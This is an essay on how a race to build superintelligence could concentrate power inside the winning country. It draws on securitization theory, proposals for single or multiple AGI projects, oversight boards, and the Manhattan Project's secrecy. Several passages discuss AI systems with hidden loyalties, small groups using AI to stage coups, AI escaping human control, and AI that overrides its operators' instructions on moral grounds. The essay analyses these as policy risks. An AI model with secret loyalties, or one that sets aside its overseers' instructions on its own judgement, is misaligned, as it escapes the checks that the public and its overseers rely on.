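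Ordinary people would have more leverage if winning the race depended on the whole economy adopting AI. Workers and small firms would have to learn to use it, and the government might need to promise them protection from job losses to get their help. China's AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, is closer to this kind of contest than a secret project to build superintelligence. Large public budgets for AI would also return some power to taxpayers and the legislators who represent them.

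### AI as a security issue

Scholars have applied only one of these theories, securitization theory, to AI at much length. Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argues that the central government presented AI as a security issue to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The message drew on old anxieties about technological weakness and on the party's concern for its own security. Zeng warned that this could make China's AI industry more inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt the country's ambition to lead the world in AI.

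Zeng's account suggests that even an authoritarian government needs an audience, since local officials and companies can be slow to cooperate. But the theory's final step, the use of exceptional measures, is harder to identify in China. The Communist Party doesn't need an emergency to overrule a court or a newspaper, so its exceptional measures may look much like its ordinary ones. An American government that acquired the same powers would change much more. A race that securitizes AI equally on both sides could therefore do more damage to the preferred winner than to its rival.

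Alexandr Wang's newspaper advertisement about the "AI War" was a clear securitizing move, addressed to President Trump, who had the power to act. It succeeded as securitization only if Trump took some exceptional measure because he accepted its claim. That is hard to establish because many other people were also urging him to support the industry.

The website that opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, fits the theory less well because its warning about China was an argument against a new law, not a request for emergency powers. Much American talk of an AI race is also an argument against new laws. Such arguments can still weaken checks and balances, but someone who looks only for exceptional measures would miss this effect.

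Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritization for cases where the threat is to something larger than a nation. When researchers warn that AI could cause human extinction, the referent object is humanity and the natural response is cooperation between rivals, whereas politicians' warnings that China could win make the nation the referent object and naturally lead to speed and secrecy. Nathan Sears, in a 2023 doctoral thesis, blamed great-power rivalry for states' failure to treat dangers to humanity as security threats. Warnings about extinction could also justify excessive powers, such as permanent surveillance of anyone with powerful computers, so a cooperative approach would need its own checks.

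### Evidence that would count against the theories

Most of these theories can fit almost any outcome unless someone states in advance which outcomes they rule out. Gourevitch admitted that international pressure is "underdetermining". Prussia and Poland were similarly exposed, but Prussia built a powerful absolutist state while Poland kept a weak government until its neighbours divided it up. A theory that fits both outcomes predicts little about any particular country. A better test is whether a country under severe and lasting threat can survive without concentrating power. South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s while North Korea was still a serious danger, which counts against any simple law that threat produces authoritarian rule.

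Dobreva offers Spain as a counterexample to Hintze. By his reasoning, a sea power like Spain should have become liberal, but it had a politically active army and a conservative regime. She tentatively attributes this to the power of Spain's landed upper classes. The example shows that authoritarian government can have causes other than an outside threat, but not that an outside threat has no effect.

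Lasswell set no deadline for the garrison state, so a defender can always say that it has not arrived yet. But the Cold War was a reasonable test of his theory, and the political scientist Aaron Friedberg found that the United States did not become a garrison state. An AI race would be evidence against Lasswell if, through years of intense rivalry, elected civilians kept control of the technology and could still cancel its most dangerous uses.

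Tilly warned that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and it concerns one period of European history. His argument would be a poor guide to AI if a long race left the government's power to tax, borrow and give orders unchanged. If China really is close to building superintelligence, an expensive response may be legitimate protection, but Tilly's comparison of governments to protection rackets fits better if American policy created much of the danger.

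Higgs's ratchet theory is easier to test. Researchers can list the powers a government took in a crisis, check which ones remain ten years later, and see whether governments that avoided the crisis gained similar powers. Higgs would be wrong about a particular crisis if nearly all the powers disappeared, or if the government would have acquired the rest anyway.

Securitization theory is harder to refute, partly because Wæver objects to treating it as a claim that certain conditions reliably produce certain results. Researchers can test it if they name the audience and the expected measures beforehand. An audience that accepted the threat but refused any exceptional measure would be evidence against this stricter version, as would a government that took such measures without trying to persuade anyone. Secrecy makes the second case quite likely in an AI race.

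Some cases also fit Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's argument poorly. The Soviet Union mobilized tens of millions of people in the Second World War without giving them free elections. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and Americans didn't lose the vote, although the top rate of income tax has since fallen from 70% to 37%. Laws and habits may preserve rights after the need that produced them has passed, but the theory would then have to explain for how long. In an AI race, the clearest evidence against the theory would be a government that needs very little from its citizens and still gives them new, enforceable powers over how it uses AI.

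## Arguments about who would control a national AI project

A national project to build superintelligence might need only a few thousand engineers, a supply of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Its leaders would have much less reason to bargain with the public than rulers who depended on soldiers and taxpayers.

### An advantage at home as well as abroad

The case for racing usually assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other state. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and consider what it would mean inside the winning country. A system strong enough to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat anyone in the United States who resisted the people running it. Those people might be the managers of one company, the head of a government project or a few national security officials. A coup attempt by them would be far more likely to succeed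 than past attempts, and democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence.

The argument works best against people who share Aschenbrenner's premises. It is hard to believe that superintelligence would overwhelm a nuclear power but leave Congress, the courts and the state governments as strong as before. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, so that many countries and companies have similar systems, has less reason to fear this kind of takeover but also less reason to race.

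Preventing the people who control a national AI project from using it to rule their own country would be hard but not impossible. American nuclear weapons could destroy any country, but no general has been able to use them to govern the United States. Such weapons are useless for watching, persuading or arresting people one at a time, which superintelligence could presumably do. Its controllers would still have to be able to use it against their own country without anyone else's consent, and if control were split among people with different loyalties, they would first have to agree.

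### What the race adds

Katzke and Futerman also claim that a superintelligence built in a race would "necessarily" be developed quickly, in secret and without public input. They conclude that an American victory would probably not preserve liberal democracy, and that racing therefore undermines the moral authority that was supposed to justify it.

The domestic advantage comes from superintelligence itself, so a country that built it slowly would face the same danger. Therefore, only the speed, the secrecy and the lack of public debate count towards the premium loss.

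Suppose the chance that a small group seizes the country is 8% if the United States builds superintelligence slowly and 12% if it races, and that a seizure wipes out the whole premium. Racing then lowers the expected premium from 92% to 88% of its full value, a loss of about 4%. To reach the 25% break-even loss in the earlier example, the chance of a seizure would have to rise from 8% to 31%. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely whether or not the country races has more reason to doubt the premium itself than to object to racing.

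A slower pace would give legislators time to decide who may use the system and for what. Katzke and Futerman think that keeping superintelligence compatible with democracy requires work in political philosophy, ethics and institutional design as well as engineering, and that a race may leave too little time and openness for that work. The extra time would help only if people used it to work on these questions.

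The word "necessarily" is also too strong. Much of the competition so far has been commercial, and companies that sell their models to the public reveal a good deal about what those models can do. Secrecy would grow if a government took over the work.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that secrecy could hide a US superintelligence project from China, which could watch the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers. Chinese intelligence officers might then know that the project was close to success while American voters did not know whose instructions the finished system would follow.

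### Fewer people who can refuse

People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make a takeover easier by reducing this need. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, many of the troops he sent to the National Assembly avoided using force, and legislators got into the building and voted the decree down within hours.

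AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that obey a particular leader instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people keeping the most capable systems to themselves. The leader could be a president, a general or a company executive, and the danger extends to established democracies, where coups have been rare.

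A race gives people honest reasons to concentrate control. Commanders who fear a rival will want to automate the armed forces quickly. Security officers will want to limit knowledge of the best systems to a small group, and managers will be tempted to shorten the tests that might reveal a system's hidden loyalty. The number of people able to refuse orders could fall sharply before anyone considered a coup.

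These arguments concern systems that nobody has built, so past coups can neither confirm nor refute them. Replacing an army would probably take years, even with help from superintelligence, so a legislature would have some chance to set conditions. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could also use AI to look for abuses. Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to have access to powerful systems and oversee their use. Security officers in a race will resist this, because anyone with access could be the source of a leak.

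### Whether a constitution could bind such power

Katzke and Futerman's most basic fear is that superintelligence would be so powerful that no limit on it would be credible. They draw on *Bounding Power ~∞* (2024), an essay by the political theorist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh that treats the control of superintelligence as a problem for republican constitutions, which restrain rulers through law and divided authority. The republican tradition has succeeded in restraining despots, but without credible limits on superintelligence, the best remaining outcome might be "enlightened despotism", where everyone depends on the ruler being good.

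Deudney argued in an earlier book, *Bounding Power* (2007), that people need protection from both anarchy and rulers with too much power. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, apply a similar idea to AI. They describe a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AGI to watch and control its citizens, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority to private actors that have their own AGI. On this view, a weak government that leaves everything to the companies also threatens freedom.

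The doubt about constitutional limits is strongest if one chain of command controls a single AI system. Republican constitutions have always allowed some offices to be powerful. An American president commands forces that no group of citizens could defeat, but the constitution restrains him because he needs other people to fund those forces, interpret the law and carry out his orders. Several developers with comparable systems could restrain one another in the same way. Control of a single system could also be restrained if its most dangerous uses required the consent of several independent bodies and none of them could change the system alone.

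### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared these arrangements in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect Western AI developers to work closely with the American government whether or not they all merge into one project, and ask what a merger would change.

A single national project would face less outside scrutiny than competing developers do. Competitors have the expertise to spot malpractice in one another's systems and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also encourages them to publish safety research and to convince customers that their models don't secretly favour the developer. Few outsiders could examine a single project at the same technical level, so secret loyalties in its models would be easier to hide.

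People outside the project would also have worse AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good systems soon and at a reasonable price, but a monopoly could keep its best models for itself. This would matter a great deal if those models could do most intellectual work, because newspapers, universities and state governments would be dealing with a project far more capable than they were.

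The project would also grow closer to the government. The president has limited attention, so he can control one developer much more firmly than five. The developer, in turn, would gain access to the state's money and authority.

Hadshar and Davidson think careful design could soften all of these effects. For example, the law could bar a central project from lobbying or buying media companies, and could require it to let many firms adapt and sell its models. But such safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops offering its best model loses customers to a rival, often within weeks, while a national project could break its promise to share without losing anything immediately. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

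Merging also has advantages. Western companies would no longer cut corners to beat one another, and their combined computing power might lengthen the American lead over China, leaving more time for the pause that Aschenbrenner wants. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that a single project could set one threshold for stopping without fearing that a less careful company would overtake it.

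Security is the other main attraction of a single project, which would have fewer networks to defend and more government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national effort, claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that Chinese agents have already got in. Outsiders can't easily check that, though China has an obvious incentive to try to infiltrate them.

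Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these gains are large. The government could regulate competition among several companies and provide or require strong security at each. China might answer an American merger by centralizing its own research and trying harder to steal the results. A very large project would have more bureaucracy than a small one, and more staff and buildings to protect. If the country had merged its laboratories to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to stop when they most needed to.

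Their "strongest take" is that nobody should be confident either way. Their best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if, for example, only a central project could keep its models safe from theft, or regulation failed to restrain competing companies. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many other researchers do. Someone with a much higher estimate could reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for less racing among companies.

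They think having a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A good version of either needs a capable government, to regulate several companies or to run one project. The choice therefore matters most when the government is incapable or untrustworthy. Several projects would then limit how much the government could control, but they might also race with nobody to restrain them.

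*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) makes a more confident case against merging. It argues that the United States can beat China in the quality of its AI but not at centralization, because an authoritarian state "pays no domestic price for it". If so, a centralized American project would give up much of its advantage to compete where China is strongest. This contrast is too simple, though. Jinghan Zeng's warning that treating AI as a security issue could turn China's industry inward suggests that centralization could hurt China too, and many Chinese companies compete with one another in AI.

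### The case for putting the government in charge

Aschenbrenner thinks the government will take control in any event. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that officials will seem to be asleep until AGI is close and then act all at once, as they did in the Second World War and during COVID. He expects the government to be "at the helm" and the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

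*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by Dubach, quotes Aschenbrenner as writing that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in technology, though he makes a huge exception for a national AI project. He reassures readers that American checks and balances have lasted for more than 200 years, through several technological revolutions. This is a serious argument, since those checks also survived a civil war and two world wars. But every president in those years needed very large numbers of people to carry out his orders, so the record is weak evidence that the checks would restrain a president who could use AI instead.

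Other supporters of government control argue that without it, the head of a company would hold this power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which the first project to build AGI becomes so powerful that it is in effect a world government. If a private company built AGI first, the AI would by default answer to the chief executive or the board. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even if the board prevailed, a handful of large shareholders would have the final say. Democratic governments have a long record of managing political power, which company law was not designed to do.

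People inside the industry have had the same fear. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a 2017 memo in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that a proposed structure would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to.

Forethought describes its conclusions as weakly held, and its reasoning includes a strong argument against them. A company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world because the state has an army and can monitor the company or take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, so putting the state in charge takes control from an unelected chief executive but also removes the most powerful check on whoever runs the project. An election gives a president limited powers for four years, and a president who used superintelligence to escape those limits could not claim that voters had agreed to it.

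Forethought therefore prefers a project that several democracies run together, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Each would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country might gain power by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years and need renegotiation, like the first agreement behind the satellite organization Intelsat. By then, people would have had more time to think about permanent institutions, perhaps with help from AI.

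Forethought considers avoiding one-person rule more important than giving everyone in the world a vote. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens increases the number of people with a say by eight orders of magnitude, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. Forethought would therefore accept a narrow coalition to prevent an autocracy. The number of people with a say is a rough measure of moral diversity, since two rival parties may hold more varied views than a million members of one party.

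Race pressure would make any such coalition harder to form. Negotiations among allies take time, and an American government that believed it was only months ahead would be tempted to proceed alone. States outside the project might also steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack it before it finished. Forethought wants the project to offer them large benefits and credible guarantees of their independence, but such guarantees would be difficult to give while keeping the project's capabilities secret.

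### Control without ownership

A government can direct a company's work without buying the company, an approach some writers call soft nationalization. According to *AGI as National Security*, an unsigned summary of Aschenbrenner's essays, he expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that depend heavily on one customer.

| Arrangement | What the government gains | Who can still refuse or object |
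|---|---|---|
| Rules on security and testing | A say over safety and access | Companies, through lawsuits and lobbying |
| Defence contracts | Use of AI for agreed purposes | Companies, when they negotiate or renew |
| Compulsory orders | First claim on chips and services | Companies in court, and Congress |
| Joint venture | Influence over development | The partner companies |
| Single project under the executive | Control over development and use | Project staff, and Congress through its budget |

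Proposals for the government to take shares in AI companies add another possibility, which depends on how many votes the shares carry.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and require companies to accept national defence contracts. A president could try to use the Act to reserve so much computing power that nobody outside the government's project could train a leading model. AI companies would keep their names and shareholders but would no longer be independent competitors. It is unclear whether a president could do this without the backing of Congress or the courts.

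In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. The steel companies had sued because they wanted their mills back. AI companies that had merged "voluntarily", in return for money and protection from competitors, might not want to sue. Whether the courts could limit government control of a national AI project may therefore depend less on how much of it the government formally owns than on whether anyone with legal standing still has a reason to object.

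### Amodei's rule

Some writers want a democracy to compete without giving up what made it worth supporting. Amodei proposes that it use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as "bright red lines". He finds autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because a democracy may need them to defend itself. For these he asks for great caution, and perhaps for direct oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

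Existing law leaves large gaps in protection against government surveillance. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have listened to all the recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made the same point on the magazine Persuasion's podcast. Surveillance laws have stayed the same, but AI has made expert attention plentiful, and its scarcity was part of what protected people. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

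The rule judges a democracy by comparing it with its adversary, which is a weakness in a long race. If China became more repressive, a democracy could become more repressive too and still look quite different from China. The rule also covers uses of AI but barely addresses who controls it, so a country could respect both red lines while a dozen officials ran the most powerful system in the world.

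Secrecy would make it hard to enforce rules about who controls a national AI project. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court approved the programme from 2006, and the public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. That correction depended on the leak and on Congress still having the power to act.

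Companies can write limits into their contracts. Spill's *How to make sure AI doesn't spy on us* recounts how Anthropic insisted on a limit on autonomous weapons in its dispute with the Pentagon. But a government in a hurry can look for a less demanding supplier, so such limits need either an industry that refuses together or a law that binds every supplier. A law with penalties, passed before the pressure peaks and open to challenge in ordinary courts, would be harder to escape. A constitutional amendment would be harder still, because Congress couldn't quietly repeal it during a crisis.

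### Checks inside a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single project safer, without taking a position on whether one would be wise. She wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid the training of larger models. At several stages, engineers would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and the board could let them continue only by a supermajority vote. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The project would also have its own auditors and an anonymous channel for dissent.

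She models the AGI board on American nuclear regulators. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party, and the Senate must confirm them. It can inspect nuclear weapons facilities, but the Energy Department doesn't have to accept its recommendations. The AGI board would have binding authority, more like that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

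The design protects the public better against an AI that escapes control than against a person who controls one. Hastings-Woodhouse treats concentration of power as outside the scope of her work, although she asks another division of the project to plan for internal power grabs. She also limits the board to technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful. A perfectly obedient AI might pass every test even if a president meant to use it against his opponents.

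Race pressure would weaken the board as well. She warns that when tests are inconclusive, fear of a rival may lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. The president would choose the board's members and might try to dismiss them. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Hanson said the president had acted without cause and against the law.

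A board would be harder to ignore if the project needed something from it. Congress could, for instance, let the project's funding lapse unless the board certified that the project had followed the rules. Leaders who wanted to ignore the board would then have to persuade Congress to pass a new budget, instead of waiting for someone to sue. Leicht makes a broader proposal in *Locked Down*. He accepts that AI carries real security risks and wants to divide responsibility for them between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organizations. If each holds information, money or legal authority that the others need, one official's change of mind can't undo the arrangement.

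Hadshar and Davidson suggest shrinking the project. It could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Those companies would have customers, lawyers and a financial interest in keeping their access. The arrangement would be most likely to last if sharing began early, before the project was strong enough to refuse. Security officials would have good reason to object, because every company with a copy of a model is another place to steal it from.

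### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If people lose the power to refuse because AI does their work, developers could try to build AI that can refuse. Katzke and Futerman compare this to wanting soldiers who disobey illegal orders. They argue that a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions.

Companies already write documents that could serve this purpose. The legal publication Lawfare describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec as working control mechanisms, because the companies use them to choose training data and decide which behaviour to reward. Developers can therefore influence how a model responds to orders. It is unclear whether a model would hold to its principles under sustained pressure from a government.

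The principles an AI company writes for its model differ from a country's constitution in who can change them. The company can rewrite the principles and train the next version on them, so they restrain the model far more than they restrain the company. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* draws on political thought from Polybius onwards to argue that constitutions work by dividing power and deterring its abuse. Polybius thought the Roman Republic was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others.

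A government project could do the same, and in a race its leaders would have a plausible reason, because an adversary's AI might follow all orders immediately while the American system first checked whether they were legal. For the safeguard against illegal orders to hold, outside inspectors would need to be able to test the model actually in use and confirm that nobody had replaced it. Changes to the model's basic principles could require approval from more than one branch of government.

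An AI system that refuses illegal orders also gives people no protection from harmful orders that are legal. Amodei says that using recordings of public conversations to sort citizens by loyalty might be legal today, and emergency powers can make more things legal. A system that obeyed the law would then help bring about the change people feared, but if it put its own moral judgement above the law, people could ask who had chosen its morals.

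### Slowing the rival

A country can also try to slow its rival instead of speeding up at home. Amodei thinks that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the critical period for AI will probably fall within those years. He thinks refusing to sell China chips and chip-making tools may be the most important single step available.

This approach would require less change in the country that uses it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that export controls raised the preferred side's chance of winning from 60% to 70% and reduced the premium by 2%, while a secret crash programme raised the chance to 80% and reduced the premium by 20%. The simple calculation, which ignores catastrophe, gives 70% × 98%, or 68.6% of the original premium, for the controls and 80% × 80%, or 64%, for the crash programme. A smaller improvement in the odds can therefore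 be worth more if it leaves the winner nearly unchanged.

Export controls on chips also have drawbacks. They encourage China to build its own chip industry and strengthen the case of Chinese officials who want to treat AI as a matter of national survival. They give American officials discretion over which companies may sell what to whom. They are also vulnerable to commercial pressure. Amodei rejects the claim that selling chips abroad helps America "win", but that claim appeals to chipmakers and to politicians who like exports. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Controls meant to last through the critical period would need a legal basis that a president could not trade away.

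Katzke and Futerman want both sides to hold back. They see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer not to build superintelligence as long as it was sure the other would not. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating even when the other keeps its word. If they are right, the main obstacle is doubt about what the rival is doing. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, and that a state could promise to hold back as long as its rival did. Aschenbrenner objects that rivals would cheat, so an agreement would depend on detecting a violation early enough to respond.

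Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the United States start now, even if it is racing, to develop ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, in a government laboratory separate from the main AGI project. For example, monitors inside chips might show whether someone was training a model beyond an agreed size. The work would need less secrecy than the main project, and other countries could help. Inspections that reassured a foreign rival could also give a country's own legislature information independent of the people running the project, if the treaty let legislators see the results.

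## The United States and the atomic bomb

Most arguments about a national AI project are predictions, but historians have had eighty years to study how the Manhattan Project affected the United States. The project, which the Army ran from 1942, was a secret crash programme to build a decisive weapon before a rival did. It cost about $2 billion and produced the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A nuclear race with the Soviet Union followed and lasted more than forty years.

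In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington the long telegram that helped shape American policy towards the Soviet Union. He ended it by warning that the greatest danger was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping". He was partly right. The race with the Soviet Union made American government more secretive and gave the president sole control of the bomb, but it changed the economy much less than many people feared, and it helped the campaign for civil rights.

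### A race that outlasted its rival

Scientists were the first to present the bomb as a matter of national survival. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The fear was reasonable. The historian Alex Wellerstein, writing on his blog Restricted Data, thinks the two countries were in similar positions until 1942. That June Arthur Compton, who led the research at the University of Chicago, wrote that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence reports and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. His warning also helped him argue for a faster American programme. At about the same time, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort.

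Evidence that Germany had dropped out of the race came slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that searched captured territory for German nuclear research, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* recounts that he later pointed out the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

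The work went on at full speed. Wellerstein names only one scientist who left the Los Alamos laboratory once Germany was out of the race, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. The others had a reason to stay because the war with Japan was still killing many people. But Japan had no serious bomb programme, and the government's science adviser Vannevar Bush had told Roosevelt in 1943 that using the bomb against Japan would change the project's emphasis. In 1954 Groves gave another reason for the work to continue, testifying that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia, then an American ally, as the enemy.

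By the end of 1944, the chance of beating Germany without racing was close to 100%. Under the break-even calculation, beating Germany could therefore no longer justify any damage at home, but nobody in charge reconsidered the project on those terms. Officials found new reasons to continue, and the institutions stayed in place.

American leaders misjudged a rival again in the late 1950s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. In September 1961 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

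### Secrecy from Congress and the vice president

Secrecy also began with the scientists. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission so that Germans could not read them. The Army then replaced this voluntary restraint with a far stricter system, according to Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of nuclear secrecy in the United States. Most workers knew only what their own jobs required. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes project security as "always watching, even if unperceived by those being watched".

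Most members of Congress did not know they were funding the bomb. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) wrote in a memo that the money had come from the budget of the Army's engineers and from a fund for "expediting production". In 1944 the administration decided it needed more than it could quietly divert. Congress approved $800 million under the same bland heading, but only seven or eight of its 531 members knew what it was for, according to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One senator got a phone call an hour before the secret briefing and was told not to tell even his own staff. When a congressman let the secret slip to a reporter, Speaker Sam Rayburn told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter didn't. The journalist Tim Weiner has argued that this spending was the first instance of the "black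 budget", which later hid many Cold War programmes.

Secrecy kept Harry Truman from learning about the bomb project, first as a senator and then as vice president. In June 1943, his Senate committee investigating waste in defence spending began asking about land purchases for the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. At Groves's urging, Stimson asked Truman to leave the site alone, and he agreed, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*. He became vice president without learning that the project existed, and received his full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after Roosevelt's death.

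Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, points out that the memo Truman read at that briefing already assumed the United States would use the bomb on Japan. Groves later called Truman's role in the bombings "one of noninterference". Truman could still have stopped the bombings, but secrecy had kept him out of the planning, and he had less than four months to question the plans.

Congress knew something about the bomb project. Patterson wrote that officials had mentioned it in general terms to a House subcommittee, and that members had heard a good deal from constituents, since about 120,000 people worked on it. Many legislators evidently chose not to ask. The secrecy worked better against Americans than against the Soviet Union, whose spies had penetrated the project. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew. Katzke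 and Futerman's fear that a rival might know more than voters about a superintelligence project therefore has a precedent.

### Born secret

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. The Army backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role. Scientists from the Manhattan Project campaigned against it, and Congress passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon instead, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act transferred the weapons programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members.

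Scientists lost the argument about openness. An early draft of the bill called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets. By the time Truman signed the Act in August, a section headed "Control of Information" had replaced the one on releasing it. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material they contain, or using that material to produce power.

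A document normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government file. The Act carried the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls" into peacetime, according to *Security Classification of Information*. It also allowed the death penalty for passing on the data in order to harm the United States.

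The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) also nationalized the field, although it listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims. The new commission owned the country's fissionable material, but private contractors ran most of its plants. Congress loosened the civilian monopoly through ordinary legislation in less than twenty years. The 1954 Act, which had almost the same phrase about competition, let companies own and operate licensed reactors, and in 1964 Congress let them own the fuel too.

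The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made declassification easier but kept the broad definition of restricted data, as the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) shows. In 1979, the government used the rules to persuade a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article, based on unclassified sources, about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether an idea can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

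Courts also became more willing to accept the government's claims of secrecy without checking them. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court sided with the government without reading the report, citing the country's "vigorous preparation for national defense". When the families saw the report almost half a century later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and little that looked like a military secret.

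### The Oppenheimer hearing

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950.

The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953 and held a closed hearing the following spring. The FBI had tapped his telephone and passed on reports of his conversations with his lawyers. The lawyers had no clearance, so they had to leave the room during some of the evidence. The three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against him, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission then voted four to one to withhold the clearance, a day before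 it would have expired.

Officials had some real grounds for concern, because Oppenheimer had lied to wartime security officers about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviet Union. But the government had known about this for years and had kept consulting him. To some of his accusers, his real offence was advising restraint during a race. Because nearly all the work was secret and the government controlled access to it, officials could end his influence without answering his arguments. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision and called the process flawed.

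### The power to launch

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, a power the race did not create. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The Army's Chief of Staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

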